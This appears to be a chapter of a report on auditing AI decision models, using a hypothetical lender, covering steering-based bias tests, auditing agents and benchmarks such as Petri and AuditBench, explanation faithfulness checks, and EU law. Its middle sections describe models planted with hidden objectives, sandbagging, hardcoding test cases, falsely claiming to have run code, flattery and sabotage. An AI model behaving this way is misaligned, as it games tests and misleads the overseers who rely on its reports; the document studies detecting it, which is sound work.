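Here h₀ is the average activation for neutral sentences and v̂ is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction. The number ρ measures the gender signal already in the application, and subtracting it gives every applicant the same neutral starting point. The vector *v* points the same way as v̂ but is scaled so that λ = −1 is strongly masculine and λ = 1 is strongly feminine by the standards of the sample sentences.

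The sensitivity score is the rate at which the output changes along *v*. If f is the rest of the model, then

S = ∇f(h)·v

The researchers steer each input at 11 values of λ, fit a straight line to the outputs, and use its slope as the score.

Suppose a lender's language model stores just two numbers at the chosen layer. The neutral average is (1, 1), v̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and *v* is (1.2, 1.6). An applicant's activation is (2.4, 1.2), so ρ is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, and removing the gender signal leaves (1.8, 0.4). If the rest of the model calculates the chance of refusal as 0.2 plus 0.1 times the first number and 0.05 times the second, steering has these effects:

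| λ | Activation | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.6, −1.2) | 20% |
| 0 | (1.8, 0.4) | 40% |
| 1 | (3.0, 2.0) | 60% |

The sensitivity is 20 percentage points per unit of λ, which would fail almost any threshold. Now suppose the rest of the model calculates 0.2 plus 0.08 times the first number minus 0.06 times the second. The chance of refusal is then 32 percent at every value of λ. This model represents gender just as clearly but does not use it in the decision, so finding gender in the activations is not enough to show bias.

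### Four decisions tested from inside and outside

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four simulated decisions.

| Task | Input | Output | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Something the defendant said, in one of two dialects | Convict or acquit; life or death sentence | Race |
| Credit scoring | 1,000 German loan applicants' records | Good or bad credit risk | Gender |
| University admission | Grades, clubs, recommendation letters and a first name | Admit or not | Gender and race |
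| Medical diagnosis | Questions from medical board exams | Share of probability on the right answer | Gender and race |

They used three general open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights and, for every task except admissions, a model specialised in law, finance or medicine. For comparison, they ran black-box tests that changed the stated gender or race, the name, or the dialect.

On admissions and medicine, both methods mostly found differences of less than one percentage point. This is reassuring, since a method that reported bias everywhere would be useless. The credit results were different. The table gives the gap in "Bad" ratings, where a negative number means the model rated women "Bad" less often than men.

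| Model | Black-box, stated gender | Steering | Black-box, strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

An auditor who only switched "male" to "female" would probably have cleared the Llama model. The last column is the best evidence that steering had found a real effect. For that column, the researchers removed the stated gender, inserted first names from American birth records, and compared names given almost only to girls with names given almost only to boys. When they included less clearly gendered names, Llama's gap shrank to as little as −0.54. On the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, the methods roughly agreed, with gaps between −0.91 and −1.78, although the paper swaps two of these figures from one table to another.

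The steering scores are in slightly different units from the others. They give the change per unit of λ, and the full range from masculine to feminine spans two units.

The trial results are harder to interpret. Switching dialects changed the conviction rate of Saul-7B, the legal model, by 2.91 points, while steering towards the Black end of the race direction raised it by 19.66 points. But when the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, the model convicted Black defendants 14.70 points less often than white ones. Cyberey and colleagues treat such contradictions as evidence against black-box tests, and note that steering vectors from two datasets showed the same direction of bias throughout this task. For Saul-7B, however, the second vector gave a score of only 4.62, perhaps because it came from a different layer. The model may well be biased, but these results don't establish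 how large the bias is.

### Whether the direction carries only gender

Steering could also disturb the model's handling of legitimate information, such as credit history. To check, Cyberey and colleagues calculated a Sobol' index for each input, the share of the variation in the output that the input explains on its own:

Sₖ = Var(E[y | xₖ]) / Var(y)

For Llama-3.1-8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 when the profiles contained no gender or name. If steering interfered with credit history, this index should change. Steering changed the indices of each model's five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07.

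The method did less well on admissions. For Ministral-8B, the index for grades was 0.63 without any gender or race information. Steering lowered it to 0.58 or 0.59, a larger change than adding names (0.60) but a smaller one than stating gender and race, which raised it to 0.69. The index also assumes that inputs are independent, which is not quite true of the credit records.

A bigger limitation is that the check covers only the listed inputs. A direction built from stereotypical sentences may also represent confidence, warmth or type of job, none of which has its own field in a credit record. Capturing some of these associations is useful, because a lender can discriminate through stereotypes. But the auditor has then shown an effect of whatever the model associates with women, which is broader than an effect of being a woman. One sensible control would be to steer the same distance in random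 directions. If the refusals changed just as much, the gender result would mean little.

### Activations that no applicant would produce

The lender could object that a steered activation is artificial. Partly for this reason, Cyberey and colleagues limit λ to between −1 and 1, but they set that range using sentences chosen for their gender associations. They acknowledge that these sentences may not represent the inputs in a real audit. An ordinary loan application could easily carry a much weaker gender signal.

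The names experiment is a partial answer to the objection. Real names produced gaps close to the steering score in Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, but only about half as large in Fin-Llama3. These gaps came from the most strongly gendered names, so the steering score is closer to the worst case than to the gap for a typical applicant.

An auditor could measure ρ for a sample of real applications and report the effect only over the range they cover. In the two-number example, the chance of refusal differs by 40 points between the ends of the scale. If real applications fell between λ = −0.1 and λ = 0.1, gender would account for a difference of at most 4 points among them. The auditor should then look for a matched pair of realistic applications that reproduces the effect, since the lender cannot dismiss these as artificial.

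### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent sends the target model a prompt, reads the answer, forms a hypothesis, chooses another test and eventually writes a report. Researchers can also give it interpretability tools or a way to search the training data. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

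Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a target model using an auditor model and a judge model. A person writes a seed instruction, such as one to check whether a loan assistant becomes less helpful after learning a customer's address. The auditor invents the setting, plays the customer, makes up the results of any tools the target uses, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. The judge then scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that a test of 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions found faults including deception and cooperation with misuse.

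Because models can recognise tests, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the invented settings more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. For the third version, Anthropic developed an add-on that runs tests with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that no AI company controls it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor instead picks up a real, harmless coding session partway through and continues it for several turns. An auditor of the lender could similarly start from real conversations with applicants, if privacy rules allowed it.

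### The search for a planted objective

Nobody knows how many faults a real model has, so we can't tell what share of them an audit found. To get around this, Marks and colleagues proposed an "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trains a model to have a known fault, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The study used the model described earlier, which exploited flaws in reward models, and three of the four investigating teams found its hidden objective.

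People cannot play the same game twice because they already know the answer, but an agent can start afresh as often as necessary, which lets researchers measure whether a tool helps on average. Anthropic's investigator agent solved the game in 13 percent of runs. It often stuck with its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

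### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single game is weak evidence of which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and four training methods. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Asking the models about these behaviours rarely produces an admission.

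The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this basic version with 12 others that each had one extra tool, and ran every version 16 times on every model. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make 10 guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
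|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Steers the target towards honesty and shows the answer beside its normal one | 22.3% |
| Petri transcripts | Provides 50 conversations from an earlier Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Starts the target's answer for it, in many ways | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with helper | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
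| Text completion, with helper | Has the target continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The helper is a second language model that writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the results at once. It accounted for most of the improvement. When the agent used the same three techniques without the helper, it succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0 percent of runs, no better than with chat alone.

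The three best tools were all black-box, but white-box tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had less training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 percent without a tool to 46.9 percent across the five white-box tools. White-box tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

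This suggests that an auditor should try a wide variety of prompts before paying for access to the weights. It doesn't contradict the argument that auditors need deeper access, because the benchmark tested particular tools with one small, fairly cheap agent, and a stronger agent might use them better.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

Several tools provided good evidence but did not help the agent succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

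The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's answer with words the target would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also mislead the agent. With honesty steering, the target often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. With the Petri transcripts, the agent asked the target about a third as many questions as usual, and in half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used those questions to test ideas from Petri. This improved its results for some behaviours and worsened them for others. The agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37.

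The agent may also see the evidence but fail to work out what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent reported flattery.

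The same kind of tool could be very effective when the agent followed up a clue properly. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation and government. It then questioned the model until the bias became clear. Two of the black-box tools with helpers did better, at 15 of 16.

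Human auditors have similar trouble. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors worked with and without an AI assistant that suggested scenarios. The average share of their attempts that exposed a fault rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent with the assistant, but 35 of them found no faults either way.

### Asking the model, or retraining it

Two newer methods change the model being audited to make its behaviour easier to see. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to another version of the same model and ask that version what it has learned.

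With this add-on, the agent succeeded in 59 percent of runs on AuditBench, against 53 percent with the next-best tool in that comparison. The current version of AuditBench gives 58.0 percent for text completion, so most of the lead has gone. On a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 trained habits but never the objective behind them. It can also produce false reports. When the researchers attached it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0 percent of the answers described such behaviour, but 15.8 percent of the answers from models without this behaviour described it too.

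Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They train a copy of the model on blatant examples, but adjust only a fraction p of the available weights, and calculate

R = score after training the fraction p / score after training all of them

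where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, although ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. With 5 percent of the weights, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours the model was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Training too few weights taught the model nothing, and training all of them taught it everything, so the difference appears only in between.

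The auditor needs a suspicion to test but does not need to know what triggers the behaviour. For example, a regulator might suspect that a lender's model penalises applicants from poor postcodes only when no human will review the decision. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

### What planted faults can show about natural ones

Researchers know what a planted fault is, but it may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food. They made 61 versions and, within each family, matched how often the models showed the quirks. Four white-box methods gave very different results depending on how the researchers had planted the quirk. Mixing the quirk into a model's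 original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, often made it harder to detect than adding it afterwards. Training a fresh model on the outputs of a quirky one made it much harder still.

This suggests that many published success rates are too optimistic, but there is no simple correction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a fault can damage a model in ways that hide the fault. They examined models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which a model makes decisions by applying a secret rule to ten named fields, much as a lender's model might. When they asked one of the models to explain its decision, it gave no reason, because it had been trained only to answer yes or no.

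Wang and colleagues also built 163 medical models with a planted bias by gender, age or race and had an agent investigate them. The agent did best on race and worst on age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the results for age slightly worse. The effect of realism also varied. Race-biased models that kept more of their medical knowledge gave more clues to their bias, while gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational ability gave fewer.

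Success rates on planted faults also don't measure false accusations. An AuditBench run can count as successful despite up to nine wrong guesses, and an agent that finds a real flaw in the original Llama model gets no credit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three sabotaging models and two harmless ones, and a person working with an agent classified all five correctly. This is a good result, but the test was small and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

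A regulator can use these success rates to calculate how much a clean audit should lower its suspicion of the lender. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lender's model has a hidden rule about postcodes, and runs an agent that finds such rules 35.5 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If one run finds nothing, the chance falls only to 14 percent. With a tool that succeeds 58 percent of the time, it falls to about 10 percent. If the weaker agent finds natural faults only half as often as planted ones, a clean run leaves the chance at 17 percent.

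## Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed. Researchers who plant a fault in a model can check an auditor's answer because they already know the right one. With a real refusal, the reason isn't known in advance, so the auditor has to test the explanation against the model. There are several ways to do this, but a bad explanation can pass any one of them.

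### Randomise the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first compares explanations of the same decision before and after the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend on what the model learned. They randomised image networks one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. If an explanation looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot reflect any real connection between images and labels.

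Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of an image network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed because its pictures stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation because the method multiplies gradients by the input image, but its explanation no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these explanations.

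*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. But the test is better at rejecting methods than at ranking them. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score, because one random picture never resembles the next. The test can also penalise a faithful explanation that correctly stays similar. Suppose the auditor randomises only the lender's two output weights, changing them from 2 and −1 to −1 and 3. The refused applicant's gradient for the postcode changes from −1 to 3, but the gradients for income and missed payments stay at 0 because the income unit is still off, whatever the output weights are. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images instead of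 randomising weights, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient.

Randomisation has also exposed a weakness in how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to identify text that activated it. In the larger models, this often worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, so a feature that can be described well is weak evidence that the model learned anything meaningful. However, features from the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

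### Reset the inputs that get the blame

A more direct test is to change the inputs that an explanation identifies as causes of the decision and run the model again. Relative to the reference applicant, the refused applicant's Shapley values were −6 for missed payments, −2 for income and −1 for the postcode. The middle column below gives the refused applicant's score after the auditor changes the named inputs to the reference applicant's values. The last column gives the reference applicant's score after the auditor changes the same inputs to the refused applicant's values.

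| Inputs swapped | Refused applicant's new score | Reference applicant's new score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1, refusal | 4, approval |
| Missed payments | 3, refusal | 0, refusal |
| Postcode | 0, refusal | 7, approval |
| Income and missed payments | 7, approval | 0, refusal |
| Missed payments and postcode | 4, approval | −1, refusal |
| Income and postcode | 0, refusal | 3, refusal |

Resetting the postcode raises the score from −1 to 0. Resetting missed payments raises it to 3, the largest improvement from any single input, but the lender would still refuse the loan. The Shapley value correctly measures an input's share of the nine-point gap between two applicants, but it does not depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, a clean payment record would have been enough for approval, and the Shapley values would be the same.

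The last column shows why removing the largest contribution does not change the decision. Two missed payments alone would get the reference applicant refused, and so would a low income combined with a worse postcode. The refused applicant had all three, so removing the missed payments would still leave a refusal. If the lender wrote that missed payments were the main reason, it would be right about the score, but the applicant could easily conclude that a clean record would have secured the loan.

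*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that an input with a large importance weight may not affect the decision. Income is an even clearer example here, because its Shapley value is twice the postcode's but resetting it alone does not change the score. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, found the same problem with LIME and SHAP on standard income and credit datasets. In two of the three datasets, they could generate more counterfactuals by changing inputs outside the top three than by changing any of the top three.

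Reset tests can also favour different explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how much the result changes when the auditor resets the named inputs. Sufficiency measures how well those inputs reproduce the result on their own. If an explanation of the refusal is limited to two inputs, income and missed payments rank highest on comprehensiveness, because resetting them raises the score the most. Missed payments and the postcode rank highest on sufficiency, because they reproduce the score of −1 exactly.

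Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the tests check different claims, so an auditor must first decide what the explanation is meant to show. For example, checking whether a refusal depended on certain inputs requires a different test from checking whether those inputs were enough for a refusal.

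They give an example in which the choice matters to a loan applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Correcting either of the omitted problems would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give them no reason to check it.

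Resetting one input at a time has the opposite weakness. If either of two problems triggers a penalty and an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem appears to affect the result. When there are only a few inputs, an auditor should therefore try every combination, as in the table above.

### What to put in place of an input

Unlike the lender's inputs, the pixels in an image have no obvious replacement values. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods by replacing the pixels that each ranked highest. The order of the methods changed considerably depending on whether the replacement was noise, a fixed value or something else. They proved that this can happen even in a model that only adds up weighted inputs. For example, if a model computes 3a + b, where a is 1 and b is 5, setting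 a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b seems more important. Adding the same small amount to each input instead makes a seem more important, because the output changes three times as much for a as for b.

The replacement can also produce an image unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network rather than from lost information.

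One way to test an explanation method is to remove the pixels it ranks highest, retrain the network and measure how far accuracy falls. In an experiment using this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine explanations of many slightly altered copies of an image did better. The full experiment needed 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each, and few auditors would have the computing power for that.

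Another limitation of retraining is that the auditor tests a new network instead of the one that made the decision. The test can also miss an important input if another carries the same information. In the earlier example, half of the applicants matched the refused applicant and half matched the reference applicant, so a retrained model could tell the two groups apart by income alone, without using missed payments. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by this test alone can be misleading.

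### Repeat the explanation and compare methods

LIME samples its variations at random, so an auditor should run it with several random seeds and report how much the results vary. Repeated runs reveal random error but not systematic error. The straight-line formula for the lender's network, for example, fitted poorly even though it involved no random sampling.

Changing the reference applicant tests whether a conclusion depends on the choice of reference. Applicant A from the visual inspection has an income of 20,000 euros, no missed payments and a postcode rating of 1, which puts A exactly at the cut-off. Compared with A, the refused applicant's Shapley values are 0 for income, −4 for missed payments and −1 for the postcode. Missed payments have the largest effect with both references, so that finding is fairly robust, but income no longer contributes because A earns the same as the refused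 applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the cut-off because the applicant needs to know where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an ideal customer.

The auditor can also retrain the model with a new seed and explain the new model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a check for models that predict about equally well but get different explanations. Suppose one model's explanation ranks income first and the other's ranks missed payments first. Changing income should then affect the first model's predictions more than changing missed payments does, and the reverse should hold for the second model. If the models don't behave this way, the difference between the explanations does not reflect a real difference between the models.

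A consistent explanation can still be wrong. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test because its explanations are so consistent. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many methods share assumptions. For instance, the attributions from integrated gradients and from Shapley values both add up to the difference between two scores by design, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that such methods trivially pass a check of that total. When methods disagree, as they often do, the auditor should use the randomisation test again to find out which claim the model supports.

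### Test on a model with known answers

The strictest check uses a model that researchers built themselves. The lender's network can serve as one. If a software package uses the same reference applicant but reports a Shapley value other than −2 for income, the auditor has found a bug or an unexpected setting.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on data whose features were already known. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variation in the numbers, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found almost none of the rare features. An auditor relying on such a tool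 could miss a feature that mattered to only a few applicants.

On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose key parts they kept at or near random values. The partly random versions scored about as well as the normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for making targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72). The usual scores evidently cannot show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

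Artificial tests are limited because a real model may store information differently. In the earlier work on planted faults, detection rates depended heavily on how researchers had planted the faults. Even though every weight in the lender's network is known, several different explanations of the same refusal are correct, so knowing the weights does not settle which one counts as "the reason".

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

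*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this lack of a single right answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision. Such explanations work reasonably well when everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers are looking for a bug. But a bank and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal have opposed interests, and the bank usually provides the explanation.

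The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data, and the model itself. Many of these choices are defensible, so the bank can pick the ones that suit it without an outsider being able to prove it did anything wrong. For the invented lender, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline attributes the result entirely to the postcode, while the same method with the reference applicant as the baseline attributes most of it to missed payments. A lender that expected questions about postcodes would prefer the second explanation.

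Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom there is in choosing an explanation on real data. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On medical data, two models that agreed on 94 percent of predictions could still have different SHAP explanations for the same person. On another medical dataset, explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. Providers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

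Finally, they argue that checking an explanation requires at least being able to submit inputs to the model. An examiner who can do that could test the model for discrimination directly, without using the explanation.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. A regulator could remove much of the bank's freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference in advance. Shanklin and colleagues show that the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices, such as the reference, but they find no clear answer on how to divide joint effects. The last step of the argument also applies only to examiners, because applicants usually have one letter and no way to query the model.

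The argument is weaker against counterfactuals than against attributions, because a single query to the model can show that a counterfactual is false. If the lender tells the applicant that an income of 25,000 euros and no missed payments would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can check. But the lender can still choose which true counterfactual to mention. The argument therefore seems right about explanations that the provider selects freely, but too strong when applied to all post-hoc explanations.

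### Models that are interpretable by design

Bordt and colleagues recommend inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models for anyone unwilling to give the provider any discretion. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model in every case would make that model unnecessary. Rudin also rejects the idea that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs have clear meanings. For example, a list of three rules using age, sex and criminal history predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

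The lender's network supports Rudin's case. If postcode ratings start at 1, this rule makes exactly the same decisions:

approve if 2*i* − 4*m* − *p* ≥ 3

When *i* is at least 2*m*, the rule is a rearrangement of the network's formula and cut-off. When *i* is lower, both produce a refusal. The lender could print the rule on its application form, and applicants could check their own results by hand. Every applicant would lose four points for each missed payment.

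The rule also shows how much an attribution can depend on the form of the model. Compared with the reference applicant, the refused applicant loses 4 points under the rule for income, 8 for missed payments and 1 for the postcode. The network makes the same decisions as the rule, but its Shapley values for these features are −2, −6 and −1.

Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs like these. It is harder to make for photographs or long documents, where a model may need a lot of detail to perform well. An interpretable rule can still be unfair, and this one penalises the same postcodes as the network. The lender could also publish the simple rule but use something else.

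### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

To show that the audited model is the deployed one, the lender first has to specify a version. The version should cover the weights, the cut-off and any processing of the inputs, and for a language model also its instructions and any documents it retrieves. Each decision letter can then state which version the lender used. But even a small repair creates a new version, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that audit evidence can become outdated when the deployed model changes. A lender that rents its model from another company may not know about a change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers' unannounced updates prevent outsiders from reproducing results, and list proving a model's version as an unsolved problem for investigators with black-box access.

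A cryptographic commitment makes it possible to detect whether the lender has swapped the file. A program called a hash function turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing one weight from 2 to 2.1 produces a completely different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. The lender gives the auditor the string before the audit, and an inspector can later check the file against it. For a network this small, an outsider could guess the weights by hashing likely combinations, so the lender should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. These steps take little effort, but they prove only that the lender kept the file, not that it used the file to make decisions.

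With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender could prove that the committed weights turn the applicant's inputs into a score of −1, and the auditor could verify this without seeing the weights. The lender could also prove that the score would be 3 with no missed payments, so the auditor could trust the reset test without access to the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is manageable for the lender's network but can be a serious burden for a large language model. The proof cannot show that the lender recorded the applicant's income correctly or followed the score.

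Surprise queries test the service that real applicants use. The auditor submits ordinary-looking applications at unannounced times and compares the decisions with those of the committed model. If the two models disagree on a fraction *d* of applications, the chance of catching at least one disagreement in *n* random queries is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

When *d* is 1 percent, 100 queries give a 63 percent chance and 300 give 95 percent. One query can be enough if the auditor has a specific suspicion. For example, an auditor who suspects that the deployed network counts the postcode twice as heavily as the committed one can test an applicant with an income of 27,000 euros, no missed payments and a postcode rating of 2. The committed network gives this person 4.4 and approves, while the suspected one would give 3.4 and refuse.

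The lender may recognise the test applications and treat them differently, and the auditor needs permission to submit invented ones. With a language model, the auditor also has to repeat each query, because a single mismatch may be random.

Logs let the auditor check real decisions. The lender records the inputs, score, decision, time and model version for each application, and the auditor reruns a sample on the committed model. If each entry also includes a hash of the one before it, and the auditor regularly receives the latest hash, the lender cannot change old entries undetected. Logs take up storage and contain sensitive personal data, so the lender has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. Because the lender writes the logs, it could also leave out a decision or record false inputs. The auditor can catch some of this by asking a sample of applicants for their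 applications and decision letters and comparing them with the log.

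## What the law requires to be explained

In the EU, a refused borrower can seek an explanation under three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to significant decisions made without human involvement. The Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a borrower. The AI Act applies to decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Other rules require companies to write documents for regulators and business customers, or to pay for audits. American and British law divide these requirements differently, and American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

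### Decisions a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as ethnicity and health.

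Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The company normally has one month to reply, or up to three for complex requests. The reply must be free, concise and in plain language.

Articles 13 and 14 use the same words as Article 15 for what a company must tell people when it collects their data, before it has decided anything. Some lawyers therefore argued that a general description of the system was enough after a decision too. The main reply, in Radtke's *Right to explanation*, is that the Court had called Article 15 a genuine right of access in an earlier case about the Austrian postal service, and that such a right requires more specific information than the other two articles.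 If a general description were enough, someone who asked for an explanation after a refusal would only receive the general notice again.

### When the decision rests on someone else's score

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In case C-634/21, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

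The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal for almost all consumer loans. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, applicants would have no reliable way to find out how their score was calculated, because the lender does not know and the agency would have no duty to tell them.

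Suppose the hypothetical lender bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone who scored below 4. The agency would then owe the applicant an explanation, even though the lender sent the refusal letter. If loan officers often approved people with low scores, the agency would have a stronger argument that it owed no explanation. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

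A company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee formally approve an automated decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

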